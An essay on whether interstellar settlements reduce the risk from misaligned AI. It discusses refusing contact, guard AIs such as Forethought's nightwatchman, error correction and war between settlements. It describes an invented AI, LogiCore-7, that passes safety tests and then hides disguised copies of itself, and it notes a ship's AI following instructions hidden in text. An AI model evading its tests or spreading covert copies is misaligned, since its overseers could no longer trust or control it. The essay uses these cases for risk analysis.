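A crew that left with only simple computers would probably still take a library that explained how to build better ones. A thousand people founding a settlement would have far more work than they could do themselves, so they or their descendants would have a strong reason to build a capable AI. In doing so, they might make the same mistakes as the people they had left behind.

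*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that creating a superintelligence may always be an existential risk, even after someone elsewhere has solved alignment. Every independent settlement adds another group that might create a dangerous one. If each settlement has a chance p per century of building an AI that could destroy all the others, the chance that at least one of n settlements does so within t centuries is

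1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each settlement had a 0.1 per cent chance per century of producing such an AI, ten settlements would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one within 10,000 years. Adding settlements lowers the overall risk if each failure stays local, but raises it if one failure can spread to all the rest.

The post estimates an 80 per cent chance that a superintelligence could end even a civilisation spread across the Galaxy, partly because its author expects destructive technology to outrun any defence. That is a guess, and it contradicts Millidge's analysis of war between equals. The formula also assumes that settlers never get better at avoiding the danger. Lukas, replying to the post, expects interstellar settlement to be so slow and difficult that very capable AI will come first, leaving plenty of time to find solutions if people solve alignment. People fleeing a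 misaligned AI could not rely on this, because alignment would already have failed.

### Refusing all contact

Rendall, whose forum post answers the philosopher David Thorstad's doubts about space settlement as protection, thinks Ord's claim about AI is too strong because a signal can only do harm if someone receives it. Some groups would leave the Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and many of them would deliberately cut themselves off. Rendall admits that their controls would probably leak. Even twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be extremely clever at getting people to tune in. But with enough settlements, only a minority would have to resist.

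The smallest minority that would be enough depends on how reliably each group can keep refusing for centuries. The table assumes that bans fail independently and have the same chance of failing every year.

| Chance per year that a ban fails | One group holds out for 1,000 years | At least one of 10 does | At least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 37 per cent | 99 per cent | almost certain |
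| 0.5 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 6 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.004 per cent | 0.04 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

Rendall's argument works well in the top row but not in the bottom one. The record of human institutions doesn't show which row is realistic, since few have kept a strict rule for even a few centuries. The bans also might not fail independently, because one AI could find an approach that worked and use it on every group. But a broken ban is not always fatal, since someone who secretly listens to a message has not yet run a program.

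Settlers could not safely keep reading messages from home until a warning arrived, because the warning would travel no faster than the AI's first false message and would arrive first only if someone sent it first. They could instead store each message unopened for, say, 40 years while watching the Sun, and destroy the stored messages if they saw the Sun dim as machines surrounded it with solar collectors. This would expose an AI that expanded at once, but not one that hid for longer than the delay.

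A strict ban would deprive settlers of corrections to the ship's software, new medical knowledge and warnings from friendly people about an attack. They could still photograph the Sun and look for the flash of a launch without decoding any message. The forum post about warning aliens proposes a narrower rule of never executing, compiling or building anything from Earth until there is some way to verify who controls it. That would let settlers read news and use some of it, though they would have to judge whether a new medical treatment counted as something to build.

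Refusing a signal does not stop an attacker from sending ships or projectiles. A commenter on the same post calculates that a civilisation in Andromeda that ignored a malicious signal would gain about 280,000 years before a ship travelling at 0.9c arrived. Settlers at Proxima would gain less than six months, or 17 years if the ship travelled at 0.2c.

Isolation also does not remove an AI that is already on board or stop settlers from building one. Rendall suggests that some groups might give up all modern technology, or lose it in a catastrophe, and live as people did in the Stone Age. They could live this way only on a planet with breathable air and edible plants, because habitats need machines to maintain their air. Rendall concedes that they would lose any advantage in defending against a physical attack.

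### Would good computer security be enough?

Millidge leaves hacking out of his main analysis of war in space, but he suspects that in the long run it favours the defender, at least between advanced AI civilisations, citing cryptography. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try and adds almost nothing to the defender's work. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Ordinary computers as efficient as physics allows, using the Sun's entire power output, would need more than 10²⁰ years to try them all.

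But an attacker can usually avoid guessing a key by finding a mistake in the software, stealing the key or deceiving someone who has it. Millidge's argument is about evenly matched sides, while a young settlement would have only a few programmers and might still run the software it left with. The AI could spend centuries testing attacks on a copy of that software. A small settlement would probably also be at the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of cyberattack, where extra spending by both sides still favours the attacker. For attacks by persuasion, Millidge assumes the defender is a unified AI civilisation that constantly corrects its own errors, unlike a settlement of a thousand people with different beliefs and quarrels.

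Settlers can partly offset this inequality by keeping their receiver simple. Hippke and Learned recommend that people who send messages to aliens use only plain text, pictures and music in simple formats, and settlers could refuse to accept anything else. A small, isolated receiver that printed plain text on paper would leave even a superintelligence very little to hack. The text could still mislead whoever read it. Somebody might also scan the pages for the ship's AI to summarise, and the AI might follow instructions hidden in the text, as today's language models sometimes do.

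## Could settlers rely on AI of their own for protection?

Settlers who kept out every hostile message could still lose to an attack that left them too little time to decide how to respond. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* says that people defending a galaxy would have decades or centuries to react to a fast projectile, even if they first spotted it once it was inside the galaxy. But settlers at Proxima who first saw a 0.9c projectile 100 astronomical units away would have about 92 minutes. If they fired a laser at it immediately, the laser would have to change the projectile's sideways speed by 3.4 km per second to make it miss by 10,000 km. The required change would rise to 5.1 km per second if they talked for half an hour before firing, and to 9.8 km per second if they talked for an hour.

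Settlers could use ordinary software to fire a laser automatically at anything approaching above a set speed. But a superintelligent attacker would look for a method of attack that the settlers had not foreseen, and it might have centuries to find one. Settlers would need to develop countermeasures as quickly as the attacker devised new attacks, and to keep watch through long periods when nothing happened. An AI as capable as the attacker could do both.

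### A guard strong enough to be dangerous

The EA Forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether AIs that do what their owners intend could stop hostile ones. It warns that the more powerful a defending AI is, the more its own alignment matters. An AI that could defeat a hostile superintelligence could also defeat a settlement of a thousand people, and it would already be inside.

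Let a be the chance of an attack that would destroy the settlement if it had no guard, f the share of such attacks that a guard would stop, and m the chance that the guard itself destroys the settlement. The guard makes settlers safer only if

m < a × f / (1 − a × (1 − f))

If the chance of attack is 10 per cent and the guard would stop half of all attacks, settlers are better off with it as long as the chance that the guard itself attacks them is below about 5 per cent. Against an attacker with the Sun's whole energy output, the guard might stop only one attack in a hundred, and the limit drops to about 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows how to measure the chance that a superintelligent guard would attack the settlers.

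The forum post recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer can stop attacks that another misses. If three layers each independently miss a tenth of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. But an attacker can choose between kinds of attack such as hacking, disease or persuasion, and may need only one to succeed. If settlers have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding out against each of five kinds, their chance of holding out against all five is only about 59 per cent.

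The post illustrates the layers with an invented AI called LogiCore-7. It passes its safety tests, then hides copies of itself in neighbouring systems and disguises them as extra fault tolerance. Security software and outside monitoring detect the pattern, and people shut the AI down. In a small settlement, the guard itself might be running both the security software and the monitoring.

A defending AI that obeys its owners must also obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A hostile AI can break into computers and deceive people whenever that helps it. Settlers could pass laws that allow their defending AI to do more, but the more those laws allowed, the more harm a misaligned defending AI could do before anyone had grounds to stop it.

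### Forethought's nightwatchman

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, proposes guards of this kind in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligence that enforces a short list of rules. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Forethought took the idea from a supplement to a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.

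Forethought argues that "swift justice must be local", because punishment from another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive. Even at Proxima, a force sent from Earth at 0.2c would arrive about 25 years after a crime, and by then a fast-growing offender could be too strong to punish.

Governments have coped with slow messages before. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* describes how ancient Israelite communities relied on runners to carry laws, warnings and news of the new moon. According to a writer cited by Forethought, empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. A message to Proxima takes 17 times as long, and soldiers would take far longer.

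Forethought argues that leaving each settlement alone could be dangerous even if attacking another star is very difficult, because a settlement could do great harm without conquering anyone. It could race to seize unclaimed stars and burn much of their energy to launch ever faster probes. It might build a weapon that threatened a whole galaxy. It could also create suffering on an enormous scale within its own borders, and the difficulty of attacking it would prevent anyone from stopping it.

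The nightwatchman would therefore be stronger than everyone else in its star system. It would monitor industrial growth, inspect any new superintelligence and audit how people used their computers. It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself on board. People at different stars could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce a contract between them, which might let settlers credibly promise not to build anything dangerous. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that the nightwatchman might collect taxes for public goods. The settlers would govern themselves in everything else.

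Most of these powers restrain the settlers. They would protect a settlement from experiments by its own inhabitants, and from its neighbours if every neighbouring star had a reliable nightwatchman that stopped all attacks from leaving. But the plan works only if people can already build a superintelligence they trust. Settlers fleeing a misaligned AI would be leaving because somebody had failed to do that, and the AI guarding them might come from the same laboratories.

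Forethought thinks the rule could exempt very slow craft and craft without self-replicating machines, because they pose no threat. A generation ship at 0.01c might be allowed to travel without a guard, since a faster nightwatchman could leave centuries later and still arrive first.

### What would keep a nightwatchman faithful?

Forethought asks for complete reliability, meaning that the expected number of failures across every settlement and the whole future should be far below one. It imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of inhabited star systems. That makes at least 10¹⁵ systems, so each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be far below one in 10¹⁵. Forethought hopes to achieve this with backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification.

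A proof of this kind is only as good as the specification. The AI Futures Project's supplement, as quoted by a reader of *AI 2040 Plan A*, says that advanced AI may have to work out the exact limits of some forbidden acts. The reader gives torture and slavery as examples, and the supplement raises the question of what exactly counts as a negative experience. If people cannot define torture precisely, they cannot prove that a program forbids only torture, and they would leave part of the law to the machine that enforces it.

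A bug is another danger. If all nightwatchmen were identical, one flaw could turn every settlement's strongest machine against it. Forethought suggests using very different designs, but admits that this raises the chance that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. Ten settlements with the same design have a 1 per cent chance of all failing together. With ten independent designs, that chance is almost zero, but the chance that at least one fails rises to nearly 10 per cent. Different designs are therefore safer only if one rogue settlement cannot destroy the others.

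Updates could correct a flaw in nightwatchmen, and Forethought wants them to accept updates from "legitimate authorities", for example after everyone has voted for a new rule. For settlers with a hostile AI at home, these updates would be as dangerous as any other software from there. Forethought expects people to have made most of the important discoveries before they leave, and updates about new dangers to be unnecessary. Refugees who left in a hurry might not have made those discoveries. They would have to either accept updates and risk an enemy reprogramming their nightwatchmen, or refuse them and give up any repairs from home.

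A reader of the proposal suggested testing such arrangements inside the Solar System first, by increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and repeating. People would gain experience before distance made mistakes hard to correct, but refugees would not have time for this.

Forethought calls strong guarantees a "crux" of its argument and says it would probably oppose the plan if nobody could provide them. Such guarantees are not currently possible for a superintelligence.

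### A guard that stays on one planet

Even an AI loyal to the settlers could lose if it had too few resources. In the scenario from *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, defensive AIs stay on Earth with the institutions they obey, while a hostile one gathers enough resources in space to build a decisive weapon. The post assumes that nobody has used the first superintelligence to stop the rest.

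A reader expected the AI on Earth to have the advantage at first, but added that a swarm of collectors around the Sun could eventually produce far more energy than anything on Earth. If the escaped AI started with one megawatt of industry and doubled it every year, it would match humanity's present energy use in about 24 years. In about 37 years, it would exceed the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The defenders would have to find and destroy it within the first two or three decades.

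A guard at Proxima could have the same problem. An Earth-sized planet in Proxima b's orbit receives only about a five-millionth of the star's light, so a guard that stayed on the planet could face a machine in the same system with five million times as much power. Forethought's nightwatchman would watch for rivals and stop them while they were small, which takes far less industry than outbuilding them. But it would have to search the whole outer system for cold, hidden machines, which could take thousands of large telescopes.

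According to the post, people could support a pause in AI development, use the first aligned superintelligence to stop any hostile ones, or align defensive AI with institutions that intend to occupy space. The last option would give settlers stronger protection but less independence, because whoever controlled the AI would also control most of the star system's resources.

### Copying a guard for a thousand years

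A nightwatchman would have to keep its instructions intact for far longer than any government has lasted. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that this is possible because an institution run by loyal AI systems could store copies of everything it needed in many places, and only a disaster that struck all of those places could destroy it.

Suppose a guard's program fills one terabyte, and each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. The settlement keeps several copies, compares them once a day and resets each bit to the value most copies hold. With three copies, a bit ends up wrong only if it flips in at least two of them on the same day. If p is the daily chance of a flip, the daily chance that a given bit ends up wrong is about 3p² with three copies and 10p³ with five.

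| Copies compared each day | Expected number of wrong bits after 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 million |
| 3 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.0000000000001 |

Keeping five copies of one terabyte of data would protect it from random errors almost perfectly. This assumes that the copies fail independently, but a fault in the program that compares them, or a person with access to all of them, could change every copy at once.

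Researchers who study self-replicating alien probes have debated a similar problem. Wiley doubts that mutated predator probes could catch the others, and he thinks copying errors are very unlikely to produce such predators. A probe could carry a checksum, a short number calculated from its program, that would keep it from starting if the number no longer matched. He also compares probe replication with cell division. Filling the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that even without careful engineering, the risk for the whole Galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

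Wiley's comparison of probe replication to cell division assumes that copying an entire probe is no more likely to go wrong than dividing one cell, although a probe contains far more machinery. A predatory probe could also spread, whereas a cancer kills only one body. Wiley accepts that predators might create a "predator shadow", a region beyond them that ordinary probes never reach.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated what would happen if predators did appear. He used equations that biologists apply to foxes and rabbits. For R ordinary probes and P predators at one star, they are

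dR/dt = b₁R(1 − R/K) − d₁RP and dP/dt = b₂PR − d₂P

Here b₁ and b₂ set how fast each kind multiplies, d₁ and d₂ set how fast each kind dies, and K is the number of ordinary probes the star could support without predators. The populations balance when R = d₂/b₂. In one of Forgan's examples, a star with room for 20,000 ordinary probes ends up with about 1,000 of them and 430 predators. When he linked 500 stars and let probes travel between them, both kinds usually survived.

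Forgan concludes that predator probes would not explain why nobody has seen alien probes, because too many ordinary ones would remain. But settlers who relied on ordinary probes as guards could still lose most of them. In his example, the star has lost 95 per cent of the ordinary probes it could support, and the predators never leave.

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) looks at how probes might come to prey on one another. A probe has to recognise its own kind to avoid taking them apart for materials, and its designers might let it accept copies with small differences. If the same part of the program handles both recognition and the search for materials, one mutation is more likely to affect both. A nightwatchman that checks departing ships for a faithful copy of itself faces a similar choice about how much difference to accept. Requiring an exact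 match would block legitimate improvements, but if it allows small changes, they could add up over many generations.

Guard machines that build their own replacements could fail even if their software never changes. Kowald (2016) points out in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that machines make slightly inaccurate parts, which the next generation then uses to make its own. In his simple model, each generation works only 95 per cent as well as the one before, and probes stop reproducing once their performance falls to 10 per cent, which happens after 45 generations.

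At that rate, a guard at Proxima that rebuilt its factories every 20 years would fail after about 900 years. If it lost 1 per cent each time, it would last about 4,600 years. Kowald concedes that designers could avoid the problem, as living cells do, but thinks they would not bother, because extra quality control slows replication and people care little about what happens thousands of years later. A guard's makers would care, and could have it measure parts against something that does not wear out, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom.

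Random errors are probably the easiest part of the problem. Error correction preserves whatever the designers put in, so a guard AI that was misaligned at launch would still be misaligned a thousand years later. Having many redundant copies also makes a guard harder to switch off, as in the story of LogiCore-7.

A guard might also change on purpose. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), an earlier proposal for a peacekeeping superintelligence on Earth, says the guard can and should improve itself so that other AIs can safely become more capable. A guard at Proxima would have an even stronger reason to do so if an enemy at home was still making discoveries. But a checksum cannot show whether a redesigned mind has kept its old goals, because every improvement changes the program. Settlers could use checksums to verify a guard that never changed,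 but that guard might fall behind its enemies.

### Who would rule the settlement?

Putting a guard on every ship would decide who holds the most power in a new society before anyone leaves to found it. Some people would want to leave to escape that kind of control. Forethought quotes an essay in which Peter Thiel wrote that outer space offers a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Forethought argues that nobody should be free to leave and govern themselves entirely, because one settlement's freedom could endanger all the others.

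Forethought takes the possible loss of liberty seriously. It calls the plan a lock-in event, meaning a decision that later generations may be unable to reverse, and considers it fortunate that no past government could make its laws permanent. Making the rules hard to change would help stop dangerous people from changing them, but could also block moral progress. The nightwatchman might have to watch every large factory in the system, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought still thinks the alternatives, including a wise AI that made every important decision, could be worse.

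Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution in the wrong hands could hold on to overwhelming military and economic strength. It could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons, creating a rival institution or leaving to settle space. The nightwatchman's duties are nearly the same, and only its rules set it apart. If settlers found that it was not following those rules, they could not resist it.

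Neyman would let people change the guard's duties or retire it, but only if the world's major powers agreed. He suggests defining those powers without naming today's countries. He also considers dividing the guard into three systems, one to decide what to do, one to check that the decision is within the rules, and one to carry it out. A settlement could divide its own guard the same way, although this would help little if all three systems shared a flaw.

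One reader asked Neyman what would happen when negotiations failed. War is the last resort in disputes between countries today, and if a guard makes war impossible, whatever replaces it will affect every negotiation. Settlers who wanted to remove their guard couldn't threaten to fight or leave. They could only persuade others to vote with them, which would be very slow because they would have to wait for each reply from the Solar System.

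Neyman also objects to claiming distant space too early. He imagines a treaty of 1700 that gave England the whole Galaxy outside Earth in exchange for England's parts of Canada. He thinks nobody should honour it now, because the people who signed it did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. The same objection applies to rules that people write this century for settlers born on another planet hundreds of years from now.

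Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every star within reach and, ideally, once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Even then, settlers at Proxima could reach and endanger their neighbours in the Milky Way.

### Settlers who leave advanced AI behind

A settlement could avoid the dilemma by having no advanced AI. It would still need a good deal of automation to maintain its ship. Rock shielding needs no computer, and ordinary software could handle several other defences, such as moving habitats at random or releasing stored dust when a telescope detected the flash of a launch.

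Growth would suffer most. Without machines that copy themselves, industry would take decades rather than a year to double, and the settlers would need centuries rather than a few decades to become strong enough to stop a barrage powered by the Sun.

Such settlers would also fall behind in science, which would leave them open to weapons they had not thought of. Suppose an AI at home did ten years of human research every year, starting on the day a 0.01c ship left. Even if the crew did research at a normal human pace, they would reach Proxima about 3,800 years of human research behind.

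In return, they would have no guard that could turn on them and no superintelligence that could frighten a distant AI into striking first. An AI that worried only about rivals might leave them alone if it believed they had no superintelligence, but one that wanted the star's light would still come to take it.

The settlers would also have to enforce the ban on themselves. This would be fairly easy on a ship with no chip factory, since the crew would only have to track the computer chips they had brought. A settlement of millions with its own chip factories would need inspectors with access to all of them, in effect a human nightwatchman. The power to vote those inspectors out would protect the settlers' freedom, but they could also vote to end the ban.

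As a middle course, some settlers might use several limited systems, each built for one job. Neyman suggests something similar for Earth, with one AI guarding against disease and another against unsafe AI. A program that only searched telescope images for heat could not take over a settlement, but it also could not invent a response to an unfamiliar attack. That limitation might matter very little against an attacker with the Sun's whole energy output, because even a superintelligent guard would probably lose unless it had decades to build. It would matter much more against a small machine hidden in the outer system, which a capable guard might find and destroy in time.

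## Do interstellar settlements make humanity safer from misaligned AI?

A settlement can save people from an AI catastrophe only if it is already self-sufficient when the catastrophe comes. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Garrett (2024) suggests that most civilisations build superintelligence that destroys them before they can live securely on more than one planet. He offers this as a possible explanation for why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations.

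Garrett compares progress in AI with progress in space travel. Developers improve AI mainly with computing power and data, and an AI that improved itself would face few physical limits. Space travel needs energy, better materials, and ways to keep people healthy and governed far from home. Garrett cites predictions that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and expects a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets to take many decades and possibly centuries. If AI ends every civilisation between those two points, each one can send radio signals for only about 100 to 200 years.

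Garrett checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are using radio at any one time. With optimistic guesses about how often life and intelligence arise, the number is about 0.01 × L, where L is a civilisation's lifetime in years. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations, which fits our failure to detect any signals. But that failure is weak evidence for his theory. He notes that biologists put the chances of life and intelligence many orders of magnitude lower, in which case the Galaxy would be quiet even if civilisations lasted for millions of years.

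An AI that outlived its makers should be easier to find than they were, because machines are well suited to spreading between stars. Garrett's filter therefore has to stop the machines too, and he suggests that AI-run weapons could start a nuclear war that destroyed both the makers and their AI. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts the danger but argues that a civilisation that survived it would have good reasons to send out at least quiet probes or archives.

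The argument about timing does not depend on aliens existing, and events since 2024 support it. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, which makes sense only if developers could build it sooner. By contrast, no crew has travelled beyond the vicinity of the Moon, and the probe that a Seattle group hopes to launch towards Alpha Centauri would take 80,000 years to get there.

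Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* cites forecasts from the website Metaculus for the date of the first interstellar mission. The median is 2248, with a one-in-four chance of a launch by 2116 and a one-in-four chance of none before 2500. A crewed ship that left for Proxima in 2248 at 0.01c would arrive in 2672.

### What the insurance would cover

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Gottlieb (2023) sets out the case for settlement as insurance against extinction. A catastrophe can cause extinction only if it reaches every group of people, and a single event is much less likely to reach groups living around different stars.

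Whether interstellar settlements make humanity safer depends on the disaster. An asteroid that hit Earth would not also hit a planet orbiting Proxima, and a nuclear war on Earth would not reach that planet. Most diseases would die out on a ship during a four-century voyage. Gottlieb accepts Ord's argument that misaligned AI is a plausible exception, and concludes that settlement removes only the part of the risk that settlements do not share.

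Protecting humanity from natural disasters would reduce the total existential risk only slightly. Ord estimated the chance of a natural existential catastrophe in the next century at one in 10,000, and the chance of one from any cause at one in six. If settlement removed every natural risk, the total would fall from 16.67 per cent to 16.66 per cent.

Cost is another difficulty, because money spent on starships might save more lives elsewhere. Gottlieb reports that NASA's space shuttle carried cargo to orbit for $54,500 per kilogram, and that SpaceX is aiming for $10 with its Starship rocket. Launching a ship of 100,000 tonnes would cost about $5.5 trillion at the shuttle's price and $1 billion at SpaceX's target. Those figures cover only the trip to orbit, and a kilogram travelling at 0.01c has about 150,000 times as much kinetic energy as one in low orbit. Following Ord, Gottlieb replies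 that people find space inspiring, so much of the money would come from budgets that would never have gone to preventing catastrophes.

### Thorstad's doubt about a safe future

A settlement could survive one disaster and still leave humanity with poor prospects, because the same kinds of danger would return century after century. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out with a simple model. Suppose every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

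v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains f × v, where v is the value of one century, whatever the risk was to begin with. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that the danger is very high and also that reducing it matters more than almost anything else. To hold both views, they need what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, an idea he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It says that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. If the danger lasts N centuries and the risk then drops to r′, the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

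f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v × (1 − r′) / r′

The second part is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting a 20 per cent risk by one-tenth, measured in centuries of human existence, and finds that it depends heavily on how soon the danger ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
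|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 per cent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Sagan thought that settling space would bring the safe period, but other stars are too far away for that to happen soon. Suppose a ship reached Proxima in 2672, about six and a half centuries from now. With a 20 per cent risk each century, humanity has a 23 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the settlers' industry then doubled every 20 years, they would need another five centuries before they could stop a barrage powered by the Sun, even if the balance between attack and defence strongly favoured them. Humanity has about a 7 per cent chance of lasting until then.

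Thorstad grants that distant descendants spread over many light-years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe coming from another star, but he expects spreading that far to take many millennia. He doubts that, in the meantime, a superintelligence in control of all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Hassabis reportedly raised much the same objection with Musk.

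Readers of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* on the EA Forum disputed the assumption that risk stays constant. One pointed out that even a risk of 0.01 per cent per century makes surviving ten billion years practically impossible, which he found absurd. He argued that engineers routinely make aircraft and rockets thousands of times safer, and that a richer civilisation would presumably spend more on staying alive. Thorstad replied that in most models, humanity has a chance of lasting for ever only if risk keeps falling, at least exponentially and fast enough. He wanted to see a mechanism that would make risk fall that way.

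The same reader expected a larger population to be harder to wipe out, unless a single person who wanted to destroy everyone could do it. In that case, more people would make extinction more likely. For settlements, the question is whether AI is more like an ordinary danger or more like that exception.

AI could also end the time of perils, if people built a superintelligence that was on their side and managed the other risks well. Thorstad leaves this possibility out because it raises too many questions for one paper. Rendall considers this a serious gap and also finds it in Thorstad's later journal article, *High risk, low reward* (2023). The gap matters a great deal here because making AI safe may be the quickest way out of the danger, and it would not require anyone to leave the Solar System.

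### Would settlements fight one another?

Some critics think settlement would make people less safe. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concludes that spreading through the universe could make human annihilation more likely. Torres argues that people on different planets would become different species, with different bodies, cultures and beliefs. They would be too far apart for any government to keep the peace, and each species would have reason to fear the others. In a longer academic version of the argument, quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres says of colonisation that "the longer the delay, the better".

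The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, which deals mainly with the Solar System. As Gottlieb summarises it, Deudney expects expansion to create new opportunities for war, turn asteroids into weapons, strengthen tyrannies, produce people so different that they are effectively aliens, and bring dangers that nobody has thought of. His worry most directly related to AI is that people in space might throw off the restraints that would have kept dangerous technologies, such as superintelligence, in check on Earth.

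Gottlieb finds this example odd because settlers would know that distance does not protect them from a superintelligence, so they would have no special reason to relax the rules. He also expects superintelligence to arrive before or alongside large-scale settlement, which would make the example irrelevant. His second reply is stronger, given the forecasts. The first assumes that people who understand a danger will avoid it, but AI companies on Earth compete to build systems whose dangers they discuss openly.

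The best-known reply to Torres is Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards relatives are products of natural selection, and that beings who no longer evolve that way would lose these traits. He also thinks the fear of diversity would justify too much. If differences between people inevitably led to war, rulers would have to suppress them on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach.

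Ćirković considers interstellar war almost a contradiction in terms. An expedition would face long delays and terrible supply problems, while the defenders would be better by orders of magnitude at scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. Defenders about to lose could destroy everything worth taking except the star. An attacker who wanted resources would do better to go to one of the billions of undefended stars. Even a fanatic could spread a creed more easily by radio than by conquest.

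Ćirković makes a strong case against wars between human settlements of similar strength, but he allows an exception for a huge technological imbalance. He thinks that could arise with aliens but hardly between two branches of humanity. There would also be such an imbalance between a superintelligence and a thousand settlers. He also expects bad ideas to travel as self-reproducing software, which is one of the ways an AI could attack. A machine would not need inherited aggression to want the settlers' star, since Omohundro's argument about resources applies to minds that never evolved.

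Another of his arguments makes the outlook worse for settlers. Ćirković argues that some goals would be more common than others among future minds. He imagines one machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and another whose goal is to make spaceships. The spaceship-maker would win any conflict and fill the universe with its descendants. He finds this reassuring because senseless goals would tend to die out. But if the machines that spread best are the ones that survive, settlers are most likely to meet those machines.

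Rendall made a similar point about Bolivia and Bhutan, and adds that barriers such as the Amazon may explain why South American countries have fought so few wars. Deudney compared a settled Solar System to the scattered islands of Polynesia, "with hydrogen bombs". Rendall replies that the bombs matter less if they take so long to arrive that the islanders can prepare.

### How danger adds up across many settlements

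Stone's objection would hold even if no settlement ever attacked another on purpose. It applies to any disaster that might start in one place and spread to every inhabited star. Examples include a hostile superintelligence, self-replicating machines, vacuum decay, and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

Suppose there are 1,000 settlements, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of starting a disaster that kills everyone. Over 1,000 years they live through a million settlement-years between them, and the chance that none of them starts one is

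(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

The chance of a disaster is about 63 per cent, rising to 99.995 per cent after 10,000 years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies the same arithmetic to engineered diseases on a single planet. If a million people or groups could each end a civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, half of all such civilisations would be gone in about 700 years.

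The first few settlements can still help. Toby Ord gave a simple model of both effects in a comment on Stone's post. Each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Unless all the planets fail in the same century, the surviving planets resettle the others.

| Settled planets | All fail separately in a century | One destroys all in a century | Total risk |
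|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 0.0001 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | 0.0002 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 6 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.0006 per cent | 0.0007 per cent |
| 100 | almost zero | 0.01 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 million | almost zero | 63 per cent | 63 per cent |

In Ord's model, six planets are safest, and 10,000 are no safer than two. Ord chose the model's figures arbitrarily, and the safest number of planets depends on them. If each planet had a one-in-a-thousand chance per century of destroying all the others, three would be safest. If the chance were one in a hundred, two would be safest, with a total risk of about 3 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for one planet. The model probably overstates the safety of interstellar settlements, because a ship travelling at 0.01c could not resettle even the nearest star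 within a century.

### What the 63 per cent depends on

The calculation is correct, so the dispute is about its assumptions. The first is that a disaster at one star would destroy the settlements at all the others. If a hostile AI that took over its own settlement had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of overrunning the rest, the 63 per cent would fall to 0.1 per cent.

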